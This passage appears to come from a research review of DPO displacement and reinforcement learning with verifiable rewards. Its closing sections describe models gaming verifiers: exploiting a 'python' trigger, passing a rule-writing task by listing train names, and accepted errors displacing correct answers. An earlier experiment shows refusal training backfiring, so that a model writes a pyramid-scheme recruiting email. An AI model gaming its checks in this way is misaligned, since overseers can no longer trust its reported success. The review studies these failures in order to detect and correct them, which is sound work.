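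To test the score, DPO was run separately on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, at five levels from the lowest CHES scores to the highest. The preferred responses became more likely in the lowest-scoring groups and less likely in the higher-scoring ones, with larger drops at higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these drops. One of the highest-scoring pairs consists of two six-week workout plans, while one of the lowest-scoring consists of a full crab bisque recipe and a 16-token stub.

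The score also tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, so Razin and colleagues filtered data with a version that corrects for length.

### Training to refuse, with the opposite result

In their main experiment, the researchers tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two of the model's own responses to each request from SORRY-Bench. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both had the same label, a reward model chose between them. The researchers held back 15% of the prompts for testing and ran DPO on the rest, with no competing goal such as helpfulness.

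On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. Before training, Llama refused in both samples to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the email.

Because the models already refused most requests, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, which are similar in the way "No" and "Never" are. Training on those pairs alone also reduced refusals, and so did training on pairs with two non-refusals. Refusals also fell with IPO, which limits how far training widens the likelihood gap between the two answers.

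Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. Most of these pairs contrast a refusal with a harmful answer, and DPO on them raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked similarly, but when they kept more, the refusal rate fell again. The remedy therefore required discarding at least 85% of the data, which would be expensive if people had labelled it.

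This 2024 result comes from two fairly small models, and the paper does not claim that it happens everywhere, since DPO has made many models better at following instructions. Mouiche and Bahi's measurements confirm that preferred responses can lose probability in other models, but that is a weaker finding than a loss of refusals.

### When the fall is harmless

A preferred response is one exact wording, and its probability can fall while the model gives equally good answers that are worded differently. The refusal experiment contains an example of this. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of preferred responses.

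| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO plus an SFT term, all pairs | +20.2 | +28.6 |

Training on the filtered pairs made the recorded refusals far less likely, yet the models refused more often, so they must have been wording their refusals differently. Adding an SFT term made the recorded refusals more likely but increased the refusal rate by less than filtering did. A developer who tracks only the preferred response's probability would wrongly conclude that the SFT term worked better than filtering.

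Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, similarly argue that a dominant rejected term does no harm in their method, which uses demonstrations as preferred responses and the model's own rollouts as rejected ones. Their reason is that they want to draw the model towards the demonstrations, not to eliminate its own answers, which are often correct. They also cite theoretical work in which pushing down wrong answers moves probability to other workable solutions. But they also train with a verifier, which provides a check on where the probability goes that ordinary DPO lacks.

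The harm also depends on the task. Razin and colleagues note that few responses to a maths problem are correct, so almost any displacement there is damaging. Several earlier papers had found that DPO lowered maths and reasoning scores. Displacement may matter less for a birthday message, which can be written well in many ways, but it can still do harm when the model should refuse a request, even though there are many good ways to refuse. Developers therefore have to sample from the trained model and judge its responses to know whether a fall in the preferred answer's probability is harmless.

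### Responses outside the pairs

Displacement is hard to detect from a fixed dataset because DPO's loss evaluates only the stored responses, even though the KL penalty in its derivation covers everything the model could write. If the model starts answering the baker's problem with a recipe for bread rolls, the loss on the pair where 18 is preferred over 16 doesn't change as long as the ratio of those two answers' probabilities stays the same.

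Sampling new pairs from the current model can catch this, because once a bad response becomes common, it turns up in the samples and a judge can mark it as rejected. A single round of sampling before training can miss these responses. The refusal experiment used the model's own responses, but they came from the starting model, so the harmful answers that became common later never entered the training data.

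*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO on fixed and fresh response pairs, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For maths, a verifier sorted the model's responses into correct and incorrect, and the researchers paired one of each at random. For general instructions, they paired the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. Offline DPO took all its responses from the starting model. Semi-online DPO updated the response-generating model every few training steps, and online DPO updated it at every step.

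| Method | MATH500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model as judge and corrects for response length. On maths, updating the model that generates the responses only every 100 steps was enough to reach 58.9%, so the responses don't need to come from the current model. The comparison shows that fresh pairs help a lot, but it can't show how much of the gain comes from less displacement, because fresh pairs also reflect the model's current mistakes.

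Fresh pairs need a judge or verifier throughout training, which gives up much of DPO's simplicity. *Humanline* (2025) summarises earlier work as finding that online methods can reach better results but need more computation and are less stable, and that online DPO closes much but not all of the gap to PPO. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO performed as well as GRPO.

### Anchoring the preferred answer

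The most direct repair is to add an SFT term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The positive number λ sets the strength of the SFT term. In the opening example, changes of +1 and −2 now give a loss 3λ lower than changes of −2 and −5. Razin and colleagues prove that the term always pushes the preferred response's probability up, though λ has to be large enough to outweigh the downward effect of the rejected response. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes SLiC-HF, a method from 2023, the same year as DPO, that combines a required gap between two responses with an SFT term.

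DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the preferred response has fallen below its starting probability. If Δ_w and Δ_l are the changes in log-probability, its loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_w-\Delta_l-\lambda\max(0,-\Delta_w)]\big)$$

With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, changes of +1 and −2 still give a loss of 0.554, while changes of −2 and −5 give 0.644. Both repairs tie the model to a recorded wording, so they work best when that wording is good. If a judge had preferred 17 to 16 in the baker's problem, either repair would penalize the model for making 17 less likely.

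Developers can also filter pairs without computing CHES. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) used a judge model to score several responses per prompt and paired the best with the worst. For helpfulness, it kept a pair only if the scores differed by at least 2 points and the top score exceeded 6. It also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. A difference in score is only a rough substitute for a difference in hidden embeddings, since a judge may give quite different scores to two refusals with similar embeddings.

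In tests for *COIG-P* (2025), a Chinese preference dataset, results generally improved as the minimum score difference between paired responses rose to 2.0, then declined with stricter filtering. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that pairs of similar responses may still contain useful information, even if a DPO-style loss handles them badly. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) suggests that selecting for large differences mainly produces better preferred responses, so part of the benefit may not come from contrast.

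Newer methods control how strongly the loss changes a response's probability. Gate-DPO, from Mouiche and Bahi, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor that depends on the geometric mean of its token probabilities. With the default settings, the factor is 0.99 when that mean is 20%, 0.5 at 10% and 0.02 at 2%, so the loss barely lowers the probability of a response that is already very unlikely. On Pythia-410M, IPO and Gate-DPO both widened the gap between preferred and rejected responses by 8.48. Preferred responses fell by 0.95 with IPO but rose by 1.17 with Gate-DPO, and unrelated responses fell by 7.82 with IPO but only 1.42 with Gate-DPO. The gate therefore addresses displacement directly, although this comparison used a very small model and 5,000 pairs.

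*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts β during training. The weight on each pair normally shrinks as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' log-ratios grows, so the method lowers β to keep that weight near a target. On AlpacaEval 2, this raised the length-corrected win rate from DPO's 19.2% to 22.7% for Llama3-8B and from 17.2% to 22.1% for Qwen3-8B. But β only rescales the gap, so changes of +1 in the preferred log-ratio and −2 in the rejected one still give the same loss as −2 and −5. The higher win rates are evidence that the answers improved, but they don't show that the method fixes displacement.

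## Does RLVR find new solutions or make known ones more frequent?

RLVR checks new responses from the model throughout training, but the verifier can only reward solutions that the model writes. If the model never solves a problem, RLVR has no correct solution to make more probable.

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model can in principle produce any solution. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct one. The useful test is therefore whether the model finds a solution within a practical number of attempts. A solution that appears in one of 10,000 responses before training and in half of them afterwards is new for most practical purposes, although RLVR has only made it more frequent.

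### When every rollout fails

GRPO gets no gradient from the reward when every rollout in a group fails. If each of G rollouts passes independently with probability p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^G.

| Chance that one rollout passes | All 8 fail | All 64 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 6% | almost never |

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for groups in which every rollout passes. The model learns only from mixed groups, where some rollouts pass and others fail. If each of G rollouts passes with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G, which is highest when the model solves the problem half the time.

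Developers can get more mixed groups by filtering problems by difficulty or using a curriculum. Filtering removes problems that the model always or never solves. This saves computation but sets aside the problems that would extend the model's abilities, unless the developer tests them again as the model improves. A curriculum starts with easier problems and moves to harder ones. Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, a method it learns on one can raise its success rate on another from zero to a level GRPO can use.

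Hints make a hard problem easier by supplying part of the solution. Suppose a solution has four steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem in 0.8% of attempts, and 94% of groups of 8 attempts contain no success. If the prompt includes the first two steps, the success rate rises to 9% and the share of groups with no success drops to 47%. The developer has to withdraw the hints gradually so that the model learns to start the solution as well as finish it. Hints also require a worked solution, which ordinary RLVR does not.

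### The case that RLVR only sharpens

Researchers usually study this question with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. They sample n responses to each problem, count the c correct ones and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

then average over the problems. The fraction is the chance that k responses drawn from the n are all wrong.

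A model can improve at k = 1 and get worse at large k. For example, on a test with two problems, RLVR might make the model much better at the first but nearly stop it from solving the second.

| | Chance of solving problem 1 | Chance of solving problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. For maths, they compared Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B) and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other teams had trained with RLVR. They used six benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024. They also tested coding models and a model that solves maths problems that include images. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

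The RLVR models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models (the versions before RLVR) overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts per problem. The researchers also trained a 7B model themselves. During training, the share of training problems it solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell steadily.

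Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 rollouts helped the trained model slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes its responses more varied, didn't close the gap either. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. In each case, the trained model's pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so RLVR had made the model reliable on only some of the problems the base model could solve in 256 attempts.

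A base model might do well at large k by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model reached the answer through sound reasoning at least once on 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model on 23. On AIME 2024, the base model did so on five of the six problems they could judge clearly, and the RLVR model on four of six. Code is also unlikely to pass its tests by luck, and the coding models showed the same crossover. The AIME check is too small to settle much, but the GSM8K and coding results suggest that guessing is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

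Distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's reasoning, gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on text from DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model at every k tested. Demonstrations can contain steps that the student would almost never sample. However, the teacher had also gone through RLVR, so this comparison doesn't show where the teacher's methods came from.

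### Counting only sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k credits right answers reached through wrong reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if its answer and chain of thought (the written reasoning) are both correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with a variant of GRPO, at up to 1,024 samples per problem. An 8B model judged each chain of thought several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand.

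The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the RLVR model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because that benchmark came out after the base model's training data cutoff. The difference was small on MATH500 and AMC23, two easier benchmarks, because the base model soon found sound solutions too. There was no improvement on Minerva. The researchers suggest that training only on maths problems with whole-number answers did not prepare the model for physics and free-form answers.

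They also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning on average, even though the verifier checks only answers. Let p_c be the chance that the model's reasoning is correct, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, β the same chance for faulty reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With large groups, the average advantages are

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A\mid\text{correct}] = \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat A\mid\text{faulty}] = -\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

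Correct reasoning therefore gains on average whenever α is larger than β and the group contains both passes and failures. In the baker's example, however, RLVR raises the score of B even though faulty reasoning as a whole has a negative advantage. The theorem covers only the training problems, so evidence for better reasoning on new problems has to come from the experiments.

In a training run by Wen and colleagues with the same recipe, CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved within 20 steps of 16 parameter updates each. This early gain fits the idea that RLVR first makes the model more often use sound methods it already had. The lead at 1,024 samples is better evidence that the model became able to solve some new problems. However, that lead depends on the 8B judge, while the opposing claim about AIME depends on a handful of problems that people read.

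### Problems gained and lost

An average score can hide which problems a model gains and loses, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models problem by problem in *The Invisible Leash*. They counted a problem as gained if only the RLVR model solved it within the sampling budget, and as lost if only the starting model did. The budget ranged from 1,024 to 16,384 samples for most models and was 256 for OLMo-2-1B.

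| RLVR model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (maths only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, there is a 37% chance that none of 8,192 samples will solve it. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and the ProRL model lost more than three times as many problems as it gained.

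ProRL's developers designed it to expand what a model can do. It trains for much longer than usual, with a KL penalty whose reference model is periodically reset so that the penalty doesn't tie the model to its starting point. The developers reported solutions that they could not get by sampling the base model, mostly on tasks where that model had struggled. Four of them also worked on the analysis by Wu and colleagues, which confirms part of the claim. On three kinds of puzzle, including one version of graph colouring, the first ProRL model kept its lead over the base model up to the largest sampling budget.

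On other puzzles, the gap between the models depends on how many attempts they get. On a harder graph-colouring task, the base model solved 12% of problems in one attempt and ProRL solved 96%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL led 28% to 4% with one attempt, but the base model led 40% to 30% with 1,024.

The losses may occur because the model's answers become less varied. ProRL raised average accuracy over 32 responses per maths problem from 54.5% to 65.4%, while the entropy of the model's final answers fell by about half. If the model has converged on a wrong answer, more attempts will mostly repeat it.

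Further training does not always cause these losses. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with SFT and with DAPO, a GRPO variant. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt and SFT scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, SFT reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%. SFT matched or exceeded the base model's coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four.

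The effect of training length is less clear. In a 300-step DAPO run on a 1.5B model, pass@256 on OlympiadBench fell from 88.0% to 79.7%, with most of the drop in the second half. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training concentrates on solutions that are already likely, which can narrow the model's range, and that longer training then explores and widens it. ProRL's gains on some puzzles fit this account, but it lost more than it gained, so long training doesn't guarantee a wider range overall.

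### A few solutions from a teacher

Cai and colleagues tried to expand the range of problems a model could solve by finding those that give GRPO no signal. They sampled 256 responses to each training problem and sorted the problems by how many samples it took to get a correct answer. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to some problems it had barely solved and some it had not solved at all, using only 20 to 43 solutions per round. After that, they trained it with GRPO on problems suited to its new level. They repeated this cycle three times.

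Across five models and three maths benchmarks, this curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of the 538 test problems that the base models failed to solve within 256 samples, the models trained with the curriculum solved 226. They failed on 38 others that the base models had solved. Gains outnumbered losses by about six to one, whereas Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains for ProRL.

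The gains don't show what RLVR would discover alone, because the teacher's solutions are demonstrations. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of these solutions from the effect of choosing suitable problems. Some starting scores look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model that Wen and colleagues used to judge mathematical reasoning, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 here in one attempt. Its answers may have been cut off or in a format the checker couldn't read. If so, part of the improvement would come from learning to complete and format answers.

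Ordinary RLVR also varied widely in its effects. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. An average change near zero can therefore result from large gains and losses that cancel out.

### How the measurement changes the answer

The studies differ in what they count as a solution, how often they sample and how they train.

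| Study | What counts as solved | Samples per problem | Training | Result at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Correct answer | Up to 1,024 | Mostly released models; 832 steps for one coding model | Base models ahead |
| Wen and colleagues | Correct answer and reasoning | Up to 1,024 | Released DAPO model; gains within 20 steps in their own run | RLVR ahead on AIME, no gain on Minerva |
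| Wu and colleagues, ProRL | Correct answer | Up to 16,384 | Prolonged GRPO with resets | 48 problems gained, 175 lost |
| Wu and colleagues, DAPO on a 1.5B model | Correct answer | 256 | 300 steps | More lost than gained on five of six benchmarks |
| Cai and colleagues | Correct answer | 256 | Three rounds of teacher solutions and GRPO | 226 problems gained, 38 lost |

A problem that counts as gained at 256 samples might not count at 8,192, because the base model could have solved it with the extra samples. The result also depends on when training stops. In the 300-step run, pass@256 on AIME 2025 was 70.0% at the start, 73.3% after 150 steps and 66.7% at the end. The test has 30 problems, so these changes amount to one problem gained and then two lost.

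*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers measure RLVR gains. Some comparisons gave the RLVR model more attempts than its baseline, which makes the benefit of extra attempts look like an improvement in the model. Tu and colleagues also re-ran published models with one set of prompts and sampling settings. Open-RS3-1.5B scored 30.9% on AIME 2024, down from the 46.7% its developers had reported, while DAPO-Qwen-32B scored 51.6%, slightly above its reported 50%. The random seed and sampling settings alone can move an AIME score by 3 to 5 points. Tu and colleagues still conclude that RLVR works on tasks with a verifier, but they recommend equal budgets, several seeds and a full curve of accuracy against k, the number of attempts.

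The right k also depends on how the model is used. Someone who asks a chatbot one question benefits from a higher pass@1, even if the model has lost some rare solutions. A programmer with a good set of tests can generate hundreds of programs and keep one that passes, so coverage at large k matters more to them.

### Learning from random rewards

If RLVR mostly brings out existing abilities, it might work even with poor feedback. Shao and colleagues tested this in 2025 by assigning rewards at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in verifiers, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

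With random rewards, a correct rollout and a wrong one are equally likely to get a positive advantage, so without clipping the average policy gradient is zero. Shao and colleagues suggested that random rewards can still change the model because of GRPO's clipping rule. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping stops the update, while one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random updates could then strengthen habits the model already had, such as Qwen's tendency to reason in the style of computer code.

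Another explanation is contamination: the model may have seen the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. *Checking the Checkers* reports that on an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. In a similar test by Tu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given 80% of each problem and gave the right final answer for 58% of MATH500 but none of AIME 2025. The AIME problems are harder as well as newer, so this gap is weaker evidence of contamination than the reproduced text.

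Later experiments show that neither explanation is complete. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and that the model often improved without clipping. Random rewards also helped QwQ-32B and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In one run without clipping, the distilled Llama's MATH500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed.

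Chen and colleagues argue that a strong model writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. But in their formulas, the average push towards correct answers is zero however skilled the model is. Their argument is a better explanation of why strong models suffer less damage than of why they improve. The result for the distilled Llama can't rule out contamination, because its base and teacher models also showed contamination on MATH500.

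*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test, using newly generated arithmetic problems. It compares OLMo-2-7B at the end of pretraining with a later version trained a little further on higher-quality, task-focused text. Both versions learned from identical rollouts with identical random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the rollouts came from the later version, accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points for the earlier version and 13.7 for the later one. Memorised test problems can't explain this difference, because the problems were new, and neither can rollout quality, because both versions trained on the same rollouts.

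With rollouts from the earlier version, the later version gained only 4.5 points on average, but its best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. Picking that run requires a test with known answers, so random rewards don't remove the need for a verifier. The best runs do show how much ability a small random change can bring out. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem step by step. The best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run got above 23%.

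An improvement on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the verifier. Comparing it with a model trained on random rewards, using fresh problems, would show how much of the gain depends on correct feedback.

### New to the model or new to people

Pretraining teaches a base model many separate facts and methods, which it may occasionally combine into a proof that no person has written. If RLVR raises the chance of that proof from one in a million to one in a hundred, it has only made a possible response more frequent, but the proof is still a discovery. Conversely, a textbook proof can be new to a small model that never produces it before RLVR.

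AI systems have now proved theorems that had been open for decades or longer, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). The proof was new, but we can't tell from it how much RLVR contributed. To find out, a version of the model trained without RLVR would have to make the same attempt with the same human guidance and computing budget.

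## What can a verifier fail to see?

RLVR raises the probability of whatever the verifier accepts, so the result depends on how closely the verifier's check matches the task the developer intended. The table uses the baker's problem, whose answer is 18, to show four ways the check and the task can differ.

| Gap | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong response passes | The verifier looks for "18" anywhere in the text, and the response lists every number from 1 to 50 | 1 |
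| A right response fails | "The answer is eighteen" | 0 |
| The reasoning is faulty or irrelevant | Response B, whose two arithmetic errors cancel out | 1 |
| Nobody checks a quality that matters | Response D, "I am not sure", gets the same reward as the confident wrong answer C | 0 |

The first row shows an accepted error, a response that passes the verifier but fails the intended task. B is also an accepted error if the developer wants sound arithmetic, but it is correct if the developer wants only the number.

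### Right answers that fail the check

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured false rejections without asking anyone to judge answers. Xin took 4,990 answers known to be correct, rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, and ran four widely used maths verifiers on the results. The verifiers gave 307,420 verdicts, including some on deliberately wrong answers.

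The verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the harmless rewrites they were supposed to handle. The two lowest acceptance rates came from two configurations of the same software library, which gave different verdicts on about half of the answers. In the library's default configuration, spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. These figures don't show how many correct answers a training run would lose, because models don't add stray full stops as often as Xin did, and the study included no training.

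False rejections are also common on real model outputs. *Checking the Checkers* reports an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% of which were correct. Rule-based verifiers accepted 86% to 93% of correct maths answers on average, but only 35% to 58% of correct general science answers, which can be worded in many more ways.

If a verifier rejects a correct answer while other rollouts in its group pass, that answer gets the same negative advantage as a wrong one. The model may then learn to produce whatever form the verifier accepts. In one experiment the survey describes, a model switched to Chinese because the verifier rejected answers in English. Xu and colleagues raised average accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5% by using a small model to recover correct answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected.

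Some verifiers reject every response to a task, including correct ones. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested verifiers that language models had written for agent tasks and found that such verifiers accounted for 88% to 96% of false rejections. These tasks give GRPO no training signal, because every response gets the same reward.

### Random errors and exploitable ones

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong response with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a right one with probability ρ⁻, whatever the response looks like. The difference in average reward between a right and a wrong response is then

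$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of right ones, right responses receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so the difference, J, is 0.7. Learning is slower than with a perfect verifier but goes in the same direction. At J = 0 the reward contains no information about correctness, and below zero wrong responses receive a higher average reward than right ones.

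Some models tolerate a lot of random error. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, and to 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, which the formula doesn't predict.

Errors that a model can trigger harm training more than random ones. When Egashira and colleagues made a verifier accept wrong answers containing the word "python", training ended with 0.6% of answers correct instead of 85.6%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect. The survey concludes that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find an error and trigger it repeatedly.

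Xin found that one verifier allowed a relative difference of 0.01%, so it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was at least 10,000, and none when it was smaller. This error would be hard to exploit because a model would have to be almost right already to benefit.

### How reward rises while correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin worked out when accepted errors displace correct responses. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), they divide responses into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones. Let p_G be the probability that the model gives a correct response and p_H the probability that it gives an accepted error. The average reward is p = p_G + p_H, and the share of accepted responses that are wrong is q = p_H/p. The probability of a correct response is therefore p(1 − q), and it changes at the rate

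$$\dot p_G = (1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q$$

where a dot means the rate of change during training. The first term is the gain from more responses passing, and the second is the loss as accepted responses shift towards errors. Reward rises while correctness falls whenever

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

If a verifier's acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60% while the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 30% to 50%, the share of all responses that are both accepted and correct falls from 35% to 30%.

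The researchers also derived what makes the wrong share grow. The log-odds of an accepted error over a correct response, z = log(p_H/p_G), change at the rate

$$\dot z = p(1-p)\Big[(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N) + q\,\|\bar s_H-\bar s_G\|^2\Big]$$

Each s̄ is the direction of parameter change that most steeply raises the log-probability of one group: accepted errors (H), correct responses (G) or rejected responses (N). The second term is never negative, and it grows with q, so errors that are already common get more reinforcement. The first term is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. If it is negative enough, the wrong share shrinks even though the verifier is imperfect.

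The four-answer example shows the effect if B is an error that the verifier accepts. B starts at 20% and A, the clear and correct solution, at 10%. If the four scores follow the exact RLVR gradient with no KL penalty, the average reward rises throughout. A's probability first rises to about 15%, because A and B both gain as C declines, but then falls as B displaces A. By the time 95% of responses pass, A is down to 8% and B is at 87%.

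The analysis assumes that the verifier stays fixed and accepts every correct response. It also treats training as gradient flow, in which the parameters follow the exact gradient continuously. Real training takes finite steps and estimates the gradient from a sample of rollouts, so the formulas are only approximate.

### Why training logs are not enough

Moya and colleagues proved that no method using only the logged prompts, responses and verdicts from a training run, and numbers computed from them, can guarantee to detect errors that the verifier accepted.

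The proof compares a situation where every accepted response is correct with one where some accepted responses are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so training with the same random choices produces identical logs. Any alarm based on those logs goes off in both situations or in neither, so it is wrong in one of them.

An adjustment to training computed from the logs, such as a KL penalty, cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking fewer correct responses. If the adjustment makes one group of accepted responses rarer, it helps when that group consists of errors. But the logs would look the same if those responses were correct and the other accepted responses were the errors.

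The theorem doesn't prevent people from spotting errors that the verifier accepts. A person who reads "4 × 12 = 46" can see the mistake, but only by using knowledge of arithmetic that the verdicts don't contain. More rollouts and verdicts from the same verifier can't replace that knowledge.

### Correcting the reward with audits

Moya and colleagues propose auditing some accepted responses to check whether they are really correct. The training update then includes a push against the errors that the audits found. That push might also slow the rise in accepted responses, so they remove its component along the reward gradient. The remaining push doesn't change the acceptance rate at that moment, so any probability it takes from accepted errors goes to correct responses.

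The experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, on a task of replacing digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and wrong earlier ones, so the model could easily pass by copying the hint. The model first received SFT on a mixture of correct responses, wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and responses that it rejects, then 20 rounds of GRPO.

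| Training | Correct on test prompts |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.2% |
| GRPO, auditing a quarter of accepted responses | 95.2% |
| GRPO, auditing all accepted responses | 97.2% |

Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, almost all of them wrong. The experiment is a clear demonstration, but the researchers built the flaw in and the audits were always right. The theoretical guarantee also assumes that audits cover all accepted errors, although partial coverage was enough in the experiment. The number of audits would be a problem at larger scale. If half of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million training rollouts had passed, auditing a quarter of the passing ones would have taken more than 600,000 checks.

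### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a similar problem in released models. In their task, the model receives descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must write a rule that tells them apart, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The basic verifier applies the rule to those same trains and checks the directions. A response that only lists the eastbound trains by name also passes, although it contains no rule.

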